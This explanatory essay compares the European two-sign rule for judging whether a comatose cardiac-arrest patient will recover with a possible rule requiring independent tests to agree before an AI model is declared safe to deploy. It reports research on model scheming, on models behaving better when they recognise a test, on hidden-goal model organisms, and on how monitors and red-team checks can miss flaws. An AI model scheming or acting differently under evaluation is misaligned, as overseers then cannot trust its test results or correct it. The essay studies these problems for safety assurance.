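# Requiring agreement between independent tests before declaring an AI system safe to deploy

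## The decision to deploy and the evidence behind it

A concordance requirement is a rule that forbids an act until several different tests agree on the verdict that would justify it. Intensive-care doctors follow such a rule when a patient remains comatose after a cardiac arrest. They may not withdraw life support on the basis of a poor prognosis until they have waited for days, ruled out sedation and similar sources of error, and found at least two different tests that agree. AI companies face a similar decision when they deploy a model, which means releasing it to users or putting it to real work. They also draw on several sources of evidence, since they watch what the model does, examine what happens inside it, and pay people to make it fail. The question is what a similar rule would require before deployment, and whether the available tests are accurate enough, and different enough from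 one another, to meet it.

### Two decisions that are hard to take back

A doctor who wrongly concludes that a patient will not recover, and withdraws treatment, ends a life that would have continued. If the doctor waits, a patient who really will not recover spends more days on a ventilator, the family remains uncertain for longer, and somebody else may need the bed. Doctors who follow the rule accept these harms because withdrawing treatment by mistake is so much worse.

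*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that deployment can mean publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or offering access through the company's own servers. A company can't recall published weights but can switch off a service, though by then a user may already have the instructions for a weapon. Use inside the company also counts as deployment. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, says that some of the most severe risks, such as a model setting itself running outside its developer's control or tampering with its successor, may arise from internal use, often long before any public release.

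Unlike doctors, developers can start with a limited deployment. *長時間稼働モデル時代の安全性とアラインメント* (2026), the Japanese edition of an OpenAI post on the safety of long-running models, describes how the company gave some of its staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long stretches. OpenAI then saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and reopened limited access with closer monitoring. A flawed model had passed the original tests, and this probably did little harm only because few people were using the model and somebody was watching.

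Delay has drawbacks for AI developers too, because users go without a useful tool while rivals carry on. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026), OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively. Commercial pressure therefore favours declaring a system safe to deploy. Hospitals face pressure over beds and money, but a doctor who gives a poor prognosis has no product to launch as a result.

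The two fields use the word "positive" in ways that collide. A prognostic test in the intensive-care unit is positive when it points to a bad outcome, while an alarm for dangerous AI behaviour is positive when it goes off. Here, and throughout, a positive verdict is the one that licenses the hard-to-reverse act: "will not recover" for the patient, "safe to deploy" for the model. A false positive is then a patient who would have recovered, or a dangerous system that somebody declared safe. (The engineer who built the alarm would call the second case a false negative, because the alarm stayed silent. Readers who come from machine learning will have to turn their usual sense around.)

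This convention hides a difference. Doctors require tests to agree before they accept a pessimistic verdict, whereas a developer under the same rule would require agreement before accepting an optimistic one. When too few tests agree, the case is indeterminate and both keep testing. In the meantime, doctors continue treatment, so doubt favours the patient, but the developer holds the model back, so doubt would work against the model and the plans of everyone who spent months building it.

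### What a safety case is

A developer would defend a decision to deploy in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues define this as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting, and they derive four parts from the definition. The objective, or top claim, fixes what "safe enough" means. The evidence is the record of tests and analyses, and the argument explains why that evidence, if sound, establishes the claim. Test results alone therefore do not qualify as a safety case, and neither does a list of good practices the company followed. The scope is the stated context of use: who will have access, with which safeguards, and for how long the reasoning holds. The burden of proof lies with the developer, since the reviewer is to assume that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

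Their sketch of such a case concerns an imagined large language model that anyone with a free account can use, while an AI assistant watches for violations and alerts staff. The developer aims to show that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, defined as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. It makes an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below limits drawn by experts. The evidence includes a report on capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers. The case expires once the model has improved by more than an agreed margin, through further training or better tools around it, and the developer must then write a new one.

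Buhl and colleagues mean the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case of this form would be sound. No practical number of test runs could directly measure a risk of one in ten million a year, so the case depends on the argument that a model that failed these tasks could not cause the disaster.

The developer normally writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a version in which the reviewer is a red team that either returns the document to its writer with objections or passes it on. Companies have had similar review structures for some time. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory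 group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Outside review is newer and comes with conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for staff from the nonprofit research lab to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026. They may read selected internal alignment tests and safety case documentation, and they take no payment. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request and can ask for redactions before they publish, but the board's safety committee receives the full findings.

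Safety cases are much older than modern AI. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt them formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, assurance in industries such as energy and transport had mostly meant following fixed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. A safety case makes the operator responsible for that analysis, and in several industries a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, and some critics argue that they create false assurance.

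Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on AI safety cases starts at the end of development, when the developer takes a finished model, looks for faults, finds none that matter, and calls it safe. In aviation or nuclear power, by contrast, a safety case grows with the system from the first design to decommissioning, and testing is one step among many. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it in a test confirms some of those choices. If Feakins and colleagues are right, even perfect agreement among final tests would cover only part of what a safety case should contain.

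No full safety case yet exists in AI. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knows how to make robust arguments that frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, are safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star", but said that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The same month, Cotra (2026) observed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

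A concordance rule would also specify how many kinds of evidence must support the claim and how different they have to be, which none of the four parts of a safety case's definition does. Buhl and colleagues count it as a strength that developers may use whatever methods suit their system.

### Three kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence is what a model does and says in tests, simulations and monitored use. It includes the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, since that is part of the output. In one kind of test, an AI agent works through a long task and meets a warning or restriction that stands in its way, and the testers record whether it stops, asks or finds a way round. A favourable result shows that the agent respected the restriction in a given share of runs, on these tasks and under these conditions. How far the result generalises depends on how closely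 the test resembles real work. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length and mix of tasks in actual use. It also found that improving a model on tests built from real incidents made it safer in production.

Interpretability evidence comes from a model's weights or its internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works). Researchers might record activations while a model gives true and false answers, fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two, and then run the probe while the model answers questions about its own conduct. If the probe flags nothing, the pattern it was trained to recognise was absent on those inputs, but researchers still need separate evidence that deception always comes with that pattern. In 2024, Apollo Research judged that no existing interpretability technique was robust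 enough to support a safety case.

Red-team evidence comes from people or AI agents who deliberately search for failures. A company might give a group of specialists two weeks to get past the safeguards that stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. OpenAI distinguishes red-teamers, who try to break a particular safeguard, from subject experts, who try a model and report what it can do. Red-teamers also change their approach after each failed attempt, which a fixed test cannot do. If they find no way through, the company knows that this team failed with the access and time it had, but a better-funded team might have succeeded.

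The three categories overlap somewhat. Red-teamers mostly judge success by the model's outputs, as ordinary behavioural tests do, so only interpretability provides a different kind of evidence. Some tests also combine categories. Apollo Research mentions tests in which evaluators alter a model's activations and then watch how it behaves, as evaluators did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A favourable result in any of the three categories does not by itself show that the system is safe, so the argument for safety has to explain how the result supports that conclusion.

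### Redundant safeguards and redundant evidence

Redundancy in AI safety can mean two different things. One is redundant safeguards, which are several barriers to the same harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this "defense in depth" and describes sandboxes that contain a model during research, close monitoring once staff use it, and protections against misuse and misalignment when the public uses it. If two barriers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, only one attempt in a hundred gets past both.

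Redundant evidence is several reasons to believe the same claim. It differs from a redundant safeguard, such as a second lock on a door, which makes a burglary less likely. Having a second locksmith inspect the first lock changes only how confident the owner should be in it. The doctors' rule concerns only evidence, since a brain scan doesn't make a patient more likely to wake. A concordance rule for AI would likewise govern what a developer may believe, but would not determine how many barriers to build.

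People confuse safeguards with evidence of safety partly because one device can provide both. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions is a safeguard, and if it finds nothing to block during months of internal use, that is evidence that the model is well behaved. But if the monitor cannot recognise some kind of dangerous action, it will neither block that action nor record it. The safeguard and the evidence then fail together, so a developer who treats them as independent is counting the same monitor twice.

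### Misuse and misalignment

The evidence needed depends on whether the danger is misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm, or misalignment, where the model itself pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on the first model the company rated "Critical" in cybersecurity capability, covers robustness against abuse under one heading and alignment and monitoring under another.

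If a model is too weak to do serious damage, a single inability argument addresses both misuse by people and harmful action by the model itself. That argument no longer works for Astra and cyberattacks, because with the right tools and access Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Buhl and colleagues, the remaining options are to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophe. Red-teamers can test safeguards against misuse fairly directly, because they do what a malicious user would do. The model's own inclinations are harder to test because no person can stand in for the model in the same way.

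The extreme case is scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Apollo wants developers to be able to make four claims with confidence: that training never rewarded the model for subverting them, that strong tests and red-teaming suggest no propensity for it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice it. The first claim concerns how the company trained the model, and none of the three kinds of evidence bears on it directly. The last concerns a safeguard, so a developer would need evidence that the safeguard works.

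A misaligned model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that it is being tested, and its effects vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tentatively reported that adding one line describing a task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut an Anthropic model's cheating on that task from 34% of runs to 7%. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found no significant change from telling an agent only that it was under evaluation, but a large change from telling it what the evaluation was for.

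To learn how often tests miss a flaw, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. They therefore train models to have a particular fault, such as a hidden goal, and check whether a test finds it. These are called model organisms, a term borrowed from biology.

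## How doctors decide that a comatose patient will not recover

Doctors learn how often their tests err by examining unconscious patients and following them for months to see who recovers, because they have no equivalent of the model organisms used in AI safety research. The treatment those patients receive in the meantime can distort the estimated error rates.

When a heart stops, the brain loses its blood supply. If the brain goes without oxygen for too long, the patient may remain in a coma even after doctors restart the heart. Some of these patients wake within days, some survive with severe disability, and many die. Most of the later deaths in hospital follow a decision to withdraw life support because doctors expect a poor outcome. Studies count death, survival in a vegetative state, and dependence on others for daily care as poor outcomes, so "will not recover" here means "will not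 regain a roughly independent life".

*European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current European procedure for deciding that a comatose patient will not recover.

### Who enters the procedure, and when

The procedure applies to patients who, 72 hours or more after their circulation returned, are still not awake and score below 6 on the motor part of the Glasgow Coma Scale. Motor scores run from 1 (no movement in response to pain) to 6 (obeys commands). Resuscitation Council UK, which bases its advice on the European guideline, uses the same criteria.

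Doctors wait partly because the injury is still developing. *The neurological phoenix* (Kortli and Nasa, 2026) describes how the returning blood sets off inflammation, swelling and further cell damage that continue for 48 to 72 hours. Recovery also takes time, and patients who wake typically do so within three or four days. A test in the first hours can therefore reflect a temporary state of the brain. Many patients have a nearly flat electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) on the first day and go on to recover.

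Waiting to scan the brain mainly helps doctors find more of the damage. Nolan and colleagues cite an analysis of 356 patients in which CT scans from the first 24 hours showed swelling in 14% of those who did badly, while scans from the rest of the first week showed it in 57%. Doctors may carry out most of the tests before the 72 hours are up, but they must wait until then to draw a conclusion.

Doctors must also rule out confounders, which are conditions that change a test result without changing the brain injury. The main one is sedation, because patients on a ventilator usually receive sedatives and often drugs that paralyse the muscles. Others include low body temperature, very low blood pressure, low blood sugar, sepsis, and disturbances of metabolism or breathing.

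In their consultation draft, Nolan and colleagues borrow a rule from the diagnosis of brain death for how long sedatives must be off, which is at least five half-lives of the longest-lasting drug the patient received. By then only about 3% of the drug remains. Propofol, a short-acting sedative, has a half-life of 2.3 to 4.7 hours, so in most cases doctors need to stop it for about a day. The wait is much longer if the patient's kidneys or liver are failing or the patient had a longer-acting drug. The 72 hours are therefore a minimum, and doctors need to wait longer if the patient was still sedated on the third day.

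### The six signs

Once they have excluded confounders, doctors examine the patient and look for six unfavourable signs.

| Unfavourable sign | What it reflects | When it counts | What can mislead doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils do not react to light, and neither eye blinks at a touch on the cornea | Loss of brainstem function | 72 hours or later | Sedatives and opioids; muscle relaxants (for the blink) |
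| No N20 wave on either side | A signal from the wrist fails to reach the cortex | 24 hours or later | Electrical noise from muscles; deep barbiturate sedation |
| "Highly malignant" EEG | Severe loss of electrical activity in the cortex | After 24 hours | Sedatives |
| Neuron-specific enolase (NSE) above 60 micrograms per litre of blood | Injured nerve cells are leaking an enzyme | At 48 hours, 72 hours or both | Burst red blood cells, some tumours, differences between laboratories |
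| Status myoclonus: jerks throughout the body for 30 minutes or more | Abnormal muscle activity after severe brain injury | Within 72 hours | Lack of an agreed definition; muscle relaxants, which hide the jerks |
| Diffuse and extensive injury on CT or MRI | Swelling caused by lack of oxygen | CT early, with a repeat at 72–96 hours if the first shows nothing; MRI on days 2–7 | Differences between scanners and methods of measurement |

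The N20 is a wave that should appear in the sensory cortex about 20 milliseconds after staff stimulate a nerve at the wrist. They record the signal as it travels through the shoulder, neck and brain. A highly malignant EEG is either almost flat throughout or flat for at least half of the recording, with bursts of activity in between. On a CT scan, swelling blurs the boundary between grey and white matter. MRI shows the same injury because water moves less freely through swollen tissue.

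If two or more of the six signs are present, doctors conclude that a poor outcome is likely. Nolan and colleagues tell doctors to discuss this prognosis and the withdrawal of treatment separately, and to consider the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes when discussing withdrawal.

The case for requiring two signs is that no single test rules out false positives. A sign's specificity is the share of patients with good outcomes who did not have it, so a specificity of 99% means a false positive rate of 1%. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with poor outcomes who did have it. A missing N20 is probably the best single sign, with a specificity above 99% and a sensitivity of roughly 40%, but doctors have still made mistakes with it, in some cases because they misread a noisy recording.

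Tests are also less accurate in ordinary use than when specialists interpret them. Across the studies that Nolan and colleagues reviewed, a flat EEG after 24 hours had a false positive rate of about 0.4%. But when each hospital in a large international trial read its own recordings, the highly malignant patterns (which include burst-suppression as well as flat traces) had a false positive rate of about 7% among 845 patients.

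Requiring a second sign also lets doctors set a less extreme threshold for the first. In most studies, a threshold of 60 micrograms of NSE per litre at 48 hours avoided false positives. But a few patients have recovered with far higher levels, and in one study the threshold would have had to be 120. At that level, the blood test would miss many more of the patients who do badly. Nolan and colleagues keep the threshold at 60, partly because another sign has to confirm the result. A German guideline from 2023 sets it at 90, which reduces the risk of false positives but also makes the test less sensitive.

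The guideline strongly recommends combining several kinds of test, but grades the certainty of the supporting evidence as very low.

### Two signs with one cause

Leftover sedative alone can produce two of the six signs, which is enough for the verdict. It can weaken the reflexes, and a high enough dose can produce the burst-suppression EEG pattern that counts as highly malignant. The tests would then agree because of the drug, whatever the state of the brain. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one condition makes several tests wrong at the same time.

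Drugs interfere less with the other tests. The N20 is still present under propofol and midazolam, two common sedatives, though deep barbiturate sedation may weaken it. Sedatives do not affect the level of NSE in the blood or the appearance of a brain scan. Muscle relaxants stop the blink but make the N20 easier to read, because they remove electrical noise from the muscles.

*Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* summarises the European rule as requiring two "independent" criteria, but the rule requires only two different ones. A doctor may count missing reflexes and a malignant EEG as two signs, even though the same sedative can cause both. Doctors guard against this error by first making sure that the sedative has cleared from the patient's body. If they get that step wrong, the second sign adds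 little for this pair. A stricter rule could require at least one sign that sedation cannot cause, but this would leave more patients without a prognosis in hospitals that lack the equipment.

Sedation seems to make it harder to tell who will wake. Nolan and colleagues describe a comparison of 460 patients treated before and after a change of drugs. Those given propofol and remifentanil had far lower odds of waking late than those given the longer-lasting midazolam and fentanyl (adjusted odds ratio 0.08). Hospitals can reduce the problem by choosing short-acting drugs and by using a pupillometer, which detects small pupil movements that a doctor with a torch may miss.

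### When the tests disagree

If a patient has a malignant EEG but a normal level of NSE, doctors cannot give a poor prognosis, because only one sign is unfavourable. They look instead for favourable signs. These are a motor score of 4 or 5 (the patient pulls away from pain or reaches towards it), NSE below 17 micrograms per litre, a continuous EEG without abnormal discharges, and an MRI scan that shows no signs of injury.

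Patients with an unfavourable sign are considerably more likely to recover if they also have a favourable one. In one study that Nolan and colleagues cite, 3% of patients with a single unfavourable sign and no favourable one recovered, compared with 11% of those who had one of each. In another, 33 of 104 patients (32%) with one unfavourable sign and at least one favourable sign had a good outcome at six months. Doctors who looked only for unfavourable signs would have had less reason to expect those recoveries.

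Doctors accept weaker evidence for an optimistic prediction than for a pessimistic one, because false optimism does less harm. Among patients without two unfavourable signs, more than 60% of those with at least one favourable sign had a good outcome. The figure rose above 80% for patients with two favourable signs and no unfavourable ones. A test that is wrong this often is a good enough reason to continue treatment, though not to end it.

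If doctors find neither two unfavourable signs nor a favourable one, the outcome is indeterminate. They keep observing the patient and repeat the assessment.

A patient with two unfavourable signs and a favourable one is harder to judge. Under the "two or more" rule, the prognosis is poor. But Nolan and colleagues also write that all the methods used must agree before doctors trust the result, and that a normal or only slightly raised NSE should make them suspect an error in the other tests. On that reading, a poor prognosis requires at least two unfavourable signs, but two may not be enough, and a contrary result is a reason to recheck the tests.

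### What changed, and how American guidance differs

The European rule has become more demanding since 2015. According to *Translational approach to assess brain injury after cardiac arrest in preclinical models*, doctors using the 2015 version could act on a single strong sign, either missing eye reflexes or a missing N20, and turned to combinations of weaker signs only when neither strong sign was present. In one study, that version had a false positive rate of 7% (95% confidence interval 1 to 18%), and the errors came from the pupil sign. Requiring two signs lowered the rate to zero (0 to 8%). The intervals overlap, so the comparison supports the change but doesn't establish much about the size of the improvement.

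The 2021 version required two of the six signs. Doctors could use it only for patients with a motor score of 3 or below, who at best bent their arms abnormally in response to pain. That excluded most patients who would recover. The 2025 version covers anyone who does not obey commands, adds the favourable signs, and gives times for the N20 test and the CT scan. According to Nolan and colleagues, including more patients identified more of those with good outcomes without making predictions of a poor outcome less specific.

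American guidance also favors several kinds of test and a long wait, but does not require the same number of tests to agree. The American Heart Association's 2020 guideline counts the 72 hours from the patient's return to normal body temperature, which can be a day or more after circulation returns, and sets no number of tests that must agree. The Neurocritical Care Society's 2023 guideline grades the signs by reliability. Doctors may base a prognosis on one "reliable" sign, such as pupils that do not react after 72 hours, if they have excluded confounders and the clinical picture fits. A "moderately reliable" sign needs support from another sign. The Americans therefore trust the best individual tests more than the Europeans do, who treat all six as fallible and always require a second sign.

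### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Measuring any of these error rates requires knowing which patients would have recovered. When doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, the patient usually dies, so no one can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

Suppose a test gives a poor prognosis for 100 comatose patients, five of whom would have recovered with more time. Doctors trust the test and withdraw treatment from all 100, who then die. A researcher who later compares the predictions with the outcomes finds no errors, so the false positive rate appears to be zero and doctors have even more reason to trust the test. This effect, called the self-fulfilling prophecy, always makes a test look better than it is. It is likely to be greatest for the tests doctors trust most, because they act on those results.

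Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding a test result from the doctors who treat the patient. This is possible with a scan or an EEG, but almost impossible with a reflex that the doctor checks at the bedside. Researchers can also study patients in places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, or exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

Three early evaluations of the 2015 procedure did neither. Their reported specificity of 100% is hard to interpret because withdrawal of treatment was the most common cause of death among the patients they studied.

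### The Korean registry

Doctors in South Korea rarely withdraw life support. Youn, Park and colleagues (2022) made use of this in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, a retrospective analysis of a registry of 1,373 patients from 2015 to 2018. They excluded the only 12 patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, 256 who died before the fourth day, 249 who had already woken, 136 who were still under sedation or muscle relaxants, and some with missing data or an early discharge. That left 660 unconscious patients, of whom 108 had a good outcome six months later.

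None of those 108 had two unfavourable signs. The group was small, and the 95% confidence interval for specificity ran from 96.6% to 100%, so the data are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3.4%. The next section shows how to calculate this limit. The procedure identified 58% of the 552 patients with poor outcomes. Youn and colleagues tested the version that became the 2021 guideline, but these figures cover all unconscious patients regardless of motor score, which is close to the 2025 entry point.

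Two of the tests wrongly pointed to a poor outcome when used alone. Among patients who recovered, NSE was above 60 in 3 of the 56 who had the blood test, and early CT scans showed widespread swelling in 9 of the 99 who had them. No recovered patient had two signs, so requiring a second sign kept all 12 errors from leading to a wrong prognosis. This is the clearest evidence in the study that requiring agreement between tests is useful.

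Many of the 660 patients did not have every test. Only 150 had an N20 test and 249 an EEG. Patients with fewer than two completed tests could not show two signs, and so could not be false positives, yet the calculation includes all 108 patients with good outcomes. Some pairs of tests were done on very few patients. No patient with a good outcome had both a missing N20 and a high NSE, but the confidence interval for that pair reaches 30.8%, which implies that only about ten of them had both tests. The registry also did not record status myoclonus, because most hospitals gave muscle relaxants that would have hidden it.

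Two other multicentre studies have tested the 2021 procedure. These and the Korean study included 1,791 patients in total and reported no false positives. Nolan and colleagues single out the Korean study for its low risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### The German study

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) studied patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest, even though doctors had stopped their sedatives. The study was planned in advance and followed patients for a year. It excluded anyone from whom doctors withdrew treatment in the first four weeks. Of the remaining 101 patients, 33 had a good outcome.

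They examined four of the six signs, using the higher German threshold of 90 for NSE. For each patient, they took the latest result within 7 days and within 14 days. The table shows how many patients with good outcomes had each unfavourable sign.

| Unfavourable sign | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pupil and corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Highly malignant EEG | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
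| No N20 wave | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| NSE of 90 or more | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |
| Two or more signs | 1 of 30 | 0 of 33 |

Among the German patients who went on to do well, about one in six had missing reflexes in the first week and would have been wrongly expected to do poorly. In the Korean registry, the same sign produced no errors among 71 such patients. The German staff checked the reflexes by hand as part of a general coma score, and Goetze and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the errors. Whatever their cause, the errors are a reason not to rely on the reflexes alone.

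Goetze and colleagues emphasise that there were no false positives among patients with two or more signs. This is true of the 14-day results, in which none of the 16 patients with at least two signs had a good outcome. In the first week, however, one of 15 such patients recovered. European doctors may give a prognosis from the third day, so the first-week figure is closer to how they would use the rule.

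The patient who recovered had missing reflexes and a malignant EEG, the two signs that a sedative can cause together. The N20 was present, and NSE was raised but well below the threshold. Both unfavourable signs had gone by the second week. There is no evidence that sedation caused them, and doctors had stopped the sedatives before the patient joined the study. But a rule that required at least one unfavourable sign from outside this pair would not have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for this patient.

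Repeating the tests also helped. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first result within the 14 days instead of the last, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 18% for the reflexes and from zero to 10% for the EEG.

The study is small, and finding no errors in 33 patients is compatible with a false positive rate of about 11%. It also has a selection problem. Goetze and colleagues excluded 39 patients because doctors withdrew treatment, and some of them might have recovered if it had continued. But on every test, the excluded patients looked at least as badly injured as the patients with known poor outcomes. The N20, for example, was missing in 48% of the excluded patients with a result, compared with 7% of the patients who did badly under continued treatment and none of those who did well.

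That is reassuring up to a point. It shows that doctors mostly withdrew treatment from patients with bad test results, but the question is whether those results can be wrong. Goetze and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 101 patients and applied it to 30 of the excluded ones. It gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome, and one, a 36-year-old, only a 20% chance. The researchers acknowledge that this cannot confirm the predictions, since the deaths that followed withdrawal don't show who might have recovered.

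The study has other weaknesses. The treating doctors knew the test results and may have withheld some treatment after the first four weeks. The study did not include brain scans, and many patients had no usable N20 recording. Still, the Korean and German studies avoid the self-fulfilling prophecy in different ways, and the combined rule produced one error across both, which disappeared when doctors repeated the tests. The rule's good record is therefore unlikely to be mainly an illusion, but the studies are too small to show that the error rate is below 1%.

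### The price of caution

The rule avoids false positives partly by leaving many patients without a prognosis. In the German study, fewer than a quarter of the patients with poor outcomes had two or more signs by day 14. The figure was much higher in the Korean study, at 58%, probably because the Korean researchers could also use brain scans and set a lower threshold for NSE, and because the German study had excluded many of the most severely injured patients.

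In studies of the 2021 procedure, the prognosis remained indeterminate for almost half of the patients, and 21% of those patients recovered. If doctors had treated an indeterminate result as a poor prognosis, they would have wrongly withdrawn treatment from about one in five of these patients. Continuing treatment allowed those patients to recover, but it also meant treating roughly four others who did not recover for each one who did.

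According to *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a review of how the tests change over time, the rule classes 50 to 60% of patients as very likely to do badly. The favourable signs added in 2025 could settle many of the remaining cases, and the review estimates that only 20 to 30% of all patients would then have an uncertain prognosis.

For those patients doctors mostly have to wait, sometimes for weeks. In three studies that Nolan and colleagues cite, between 22% and 34% of patients woke late, meaning at least 48 hours after doctors stopped sedation, and between 73% and 90% of them had a good outcome. The last patient to wake did so on day 11 in one study, day 12 in another and day 23 in the third. But the chance of waking falls steadily with time, and patients who wake late generally do less well than those who wake early.

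Waiting also provides information that early tests cannot. Goetze and colleagues repeatedly scored how patients responded to sounds, touch and commands, on a scale from 0 to 23. The first score did not help predict outcomes, with a median of 1 both in patients who later did well and in those who did badly. The best score over two weeks had a median of 17 in the first group and 4 in the second. Adding it to the other tests improved predictions, but adding the best score from the first week alone did not.

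## What counts as a false positive when the verdict is "safe"

The false-positive rate of a test procedure is the share of dangerous systems that it declares safe. If 100 dangerous systems go through the procedure and five pass, the rate is 5%. Similarly, when a medical test predicts that a patient will not recover, researchers look for false positives among the patients who did recover, since only they can have received that prognosis wrongly.

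A dangerous system that passes is a false positive, even if it never harms anyone. Whether a system counts as dangerous depends on the risk limit and intended use in its safety case, so a model may be too dangerous to release as downloadable weights but safe enough to offer as a monitored service.

### How likely is a passing system to be dangerous?

A board deciding whether to approve a system that passed needs to know the chance that the system is dangerous. That chance depends on the false-positive rate, how often safe systems pass, and the base rate, which is the share of candidate systems that are dangerous.

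If 100 of 1,000 candidate systems are dangerous, a procedure that passes 5% of the dangerous systems and 80% of the safe ones will pass 5 dangerous systems and 720 safe ones. About 0.7% of the 725 systems that pass are therefore dangerous. That percentage would change a great deal with a different base rate, even if the procedure stayed the same.

| Dangerous share of candidates | Dangerous systems that pass, per 1,000 candidates | Safe systems that pass, per 1,000 candidates | Dangerous share of passing systems |
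|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 792 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 5 | 720 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 15 | 560 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 25 | 400 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 45 | 80 | 36% |

In every row, a pass divides the odds of danger by 16, which is 80% divided by 5%. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 144, and even odds become 1 to 16.

Doctors know their base rate roughly because they can count recoveries. In the Korean registry, 108 of the 660 unconscious patients had a good outcome. Nobody has a comparable count for AI systems, and a count from one generation of models might not hold for the next generation, which can do more damage. A rule can still set a limit on the false-positive rate even if the base rate is unknown. But a board that mistakes a 5% limit for the chance that its model is dangerous could worry far too much or far too little.

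The pass rate among safe systems matters too. A procedure that passes 5% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones has the same false-positive rate as the one in the example, but a pass doesn't change the odds that a system is safe. Kaur (2026) makes this point about red-teaming in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, a model that withstands it is no more likely to be safe than before.

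The 5% figure also applies only if each system goes through the procedure once. A developer who slightly adjusts a failed model and resubmits it gives a dangerous system another chance to pass. If the attempts were independent, a dangerous system would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### What a record without errors proves

Suppose a developer runs the procedure on *n* systems known to be dangerous, and it catches every one. The true false-positive rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the systems are independent draws from the population of dangerous systems, the chance of catching all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* would make the clean record a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would make it less than 5% likely, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is the one at which (1 − *p*)^*n*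 = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is more than a few dozen.

To show that the rate is at most 5%, a developer therefore needs to test the procedure on 59 dangerous reference systems without a miss (0.95^59 is 0.0485, while 0.95^58 is still just above 0.05). Showing that it is at most 1% takes 299 systems. If the procedure misses one system, the requirements rise to 93 and 473. *CORE-RL* (2026), on the reliability of AI policies trained by trial and error, uses the same formula but requires only 90% confidence, so about 45 runs without a failure are enough for a limit of 5%.

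The medical limits in the previous section come from a slightly stricter version of this calculation, which uses 0.025 in place of 0.05 because medical papers usually report an interval that leaves out 2.5% at each end. With no errors, the limit is 3.4% for 108 recovered patients and about 11% for 33.

Few collections of flawed models are large enough to show that a procedure rarely misses a flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms in *AuditBench*, with hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. A procedure that caught all 56 would have a 95% upper confidence limit of 5.2% on its miss rate, though none of the procedures they tested came close to catching them all. But the collection has only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways in the same underlying model. If a procedure that finds one flattering model usually finds the other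 three, there are fewer than 56 independent trials. Counting each behaviour once leaves 14 trials and raises the limit to 19%.

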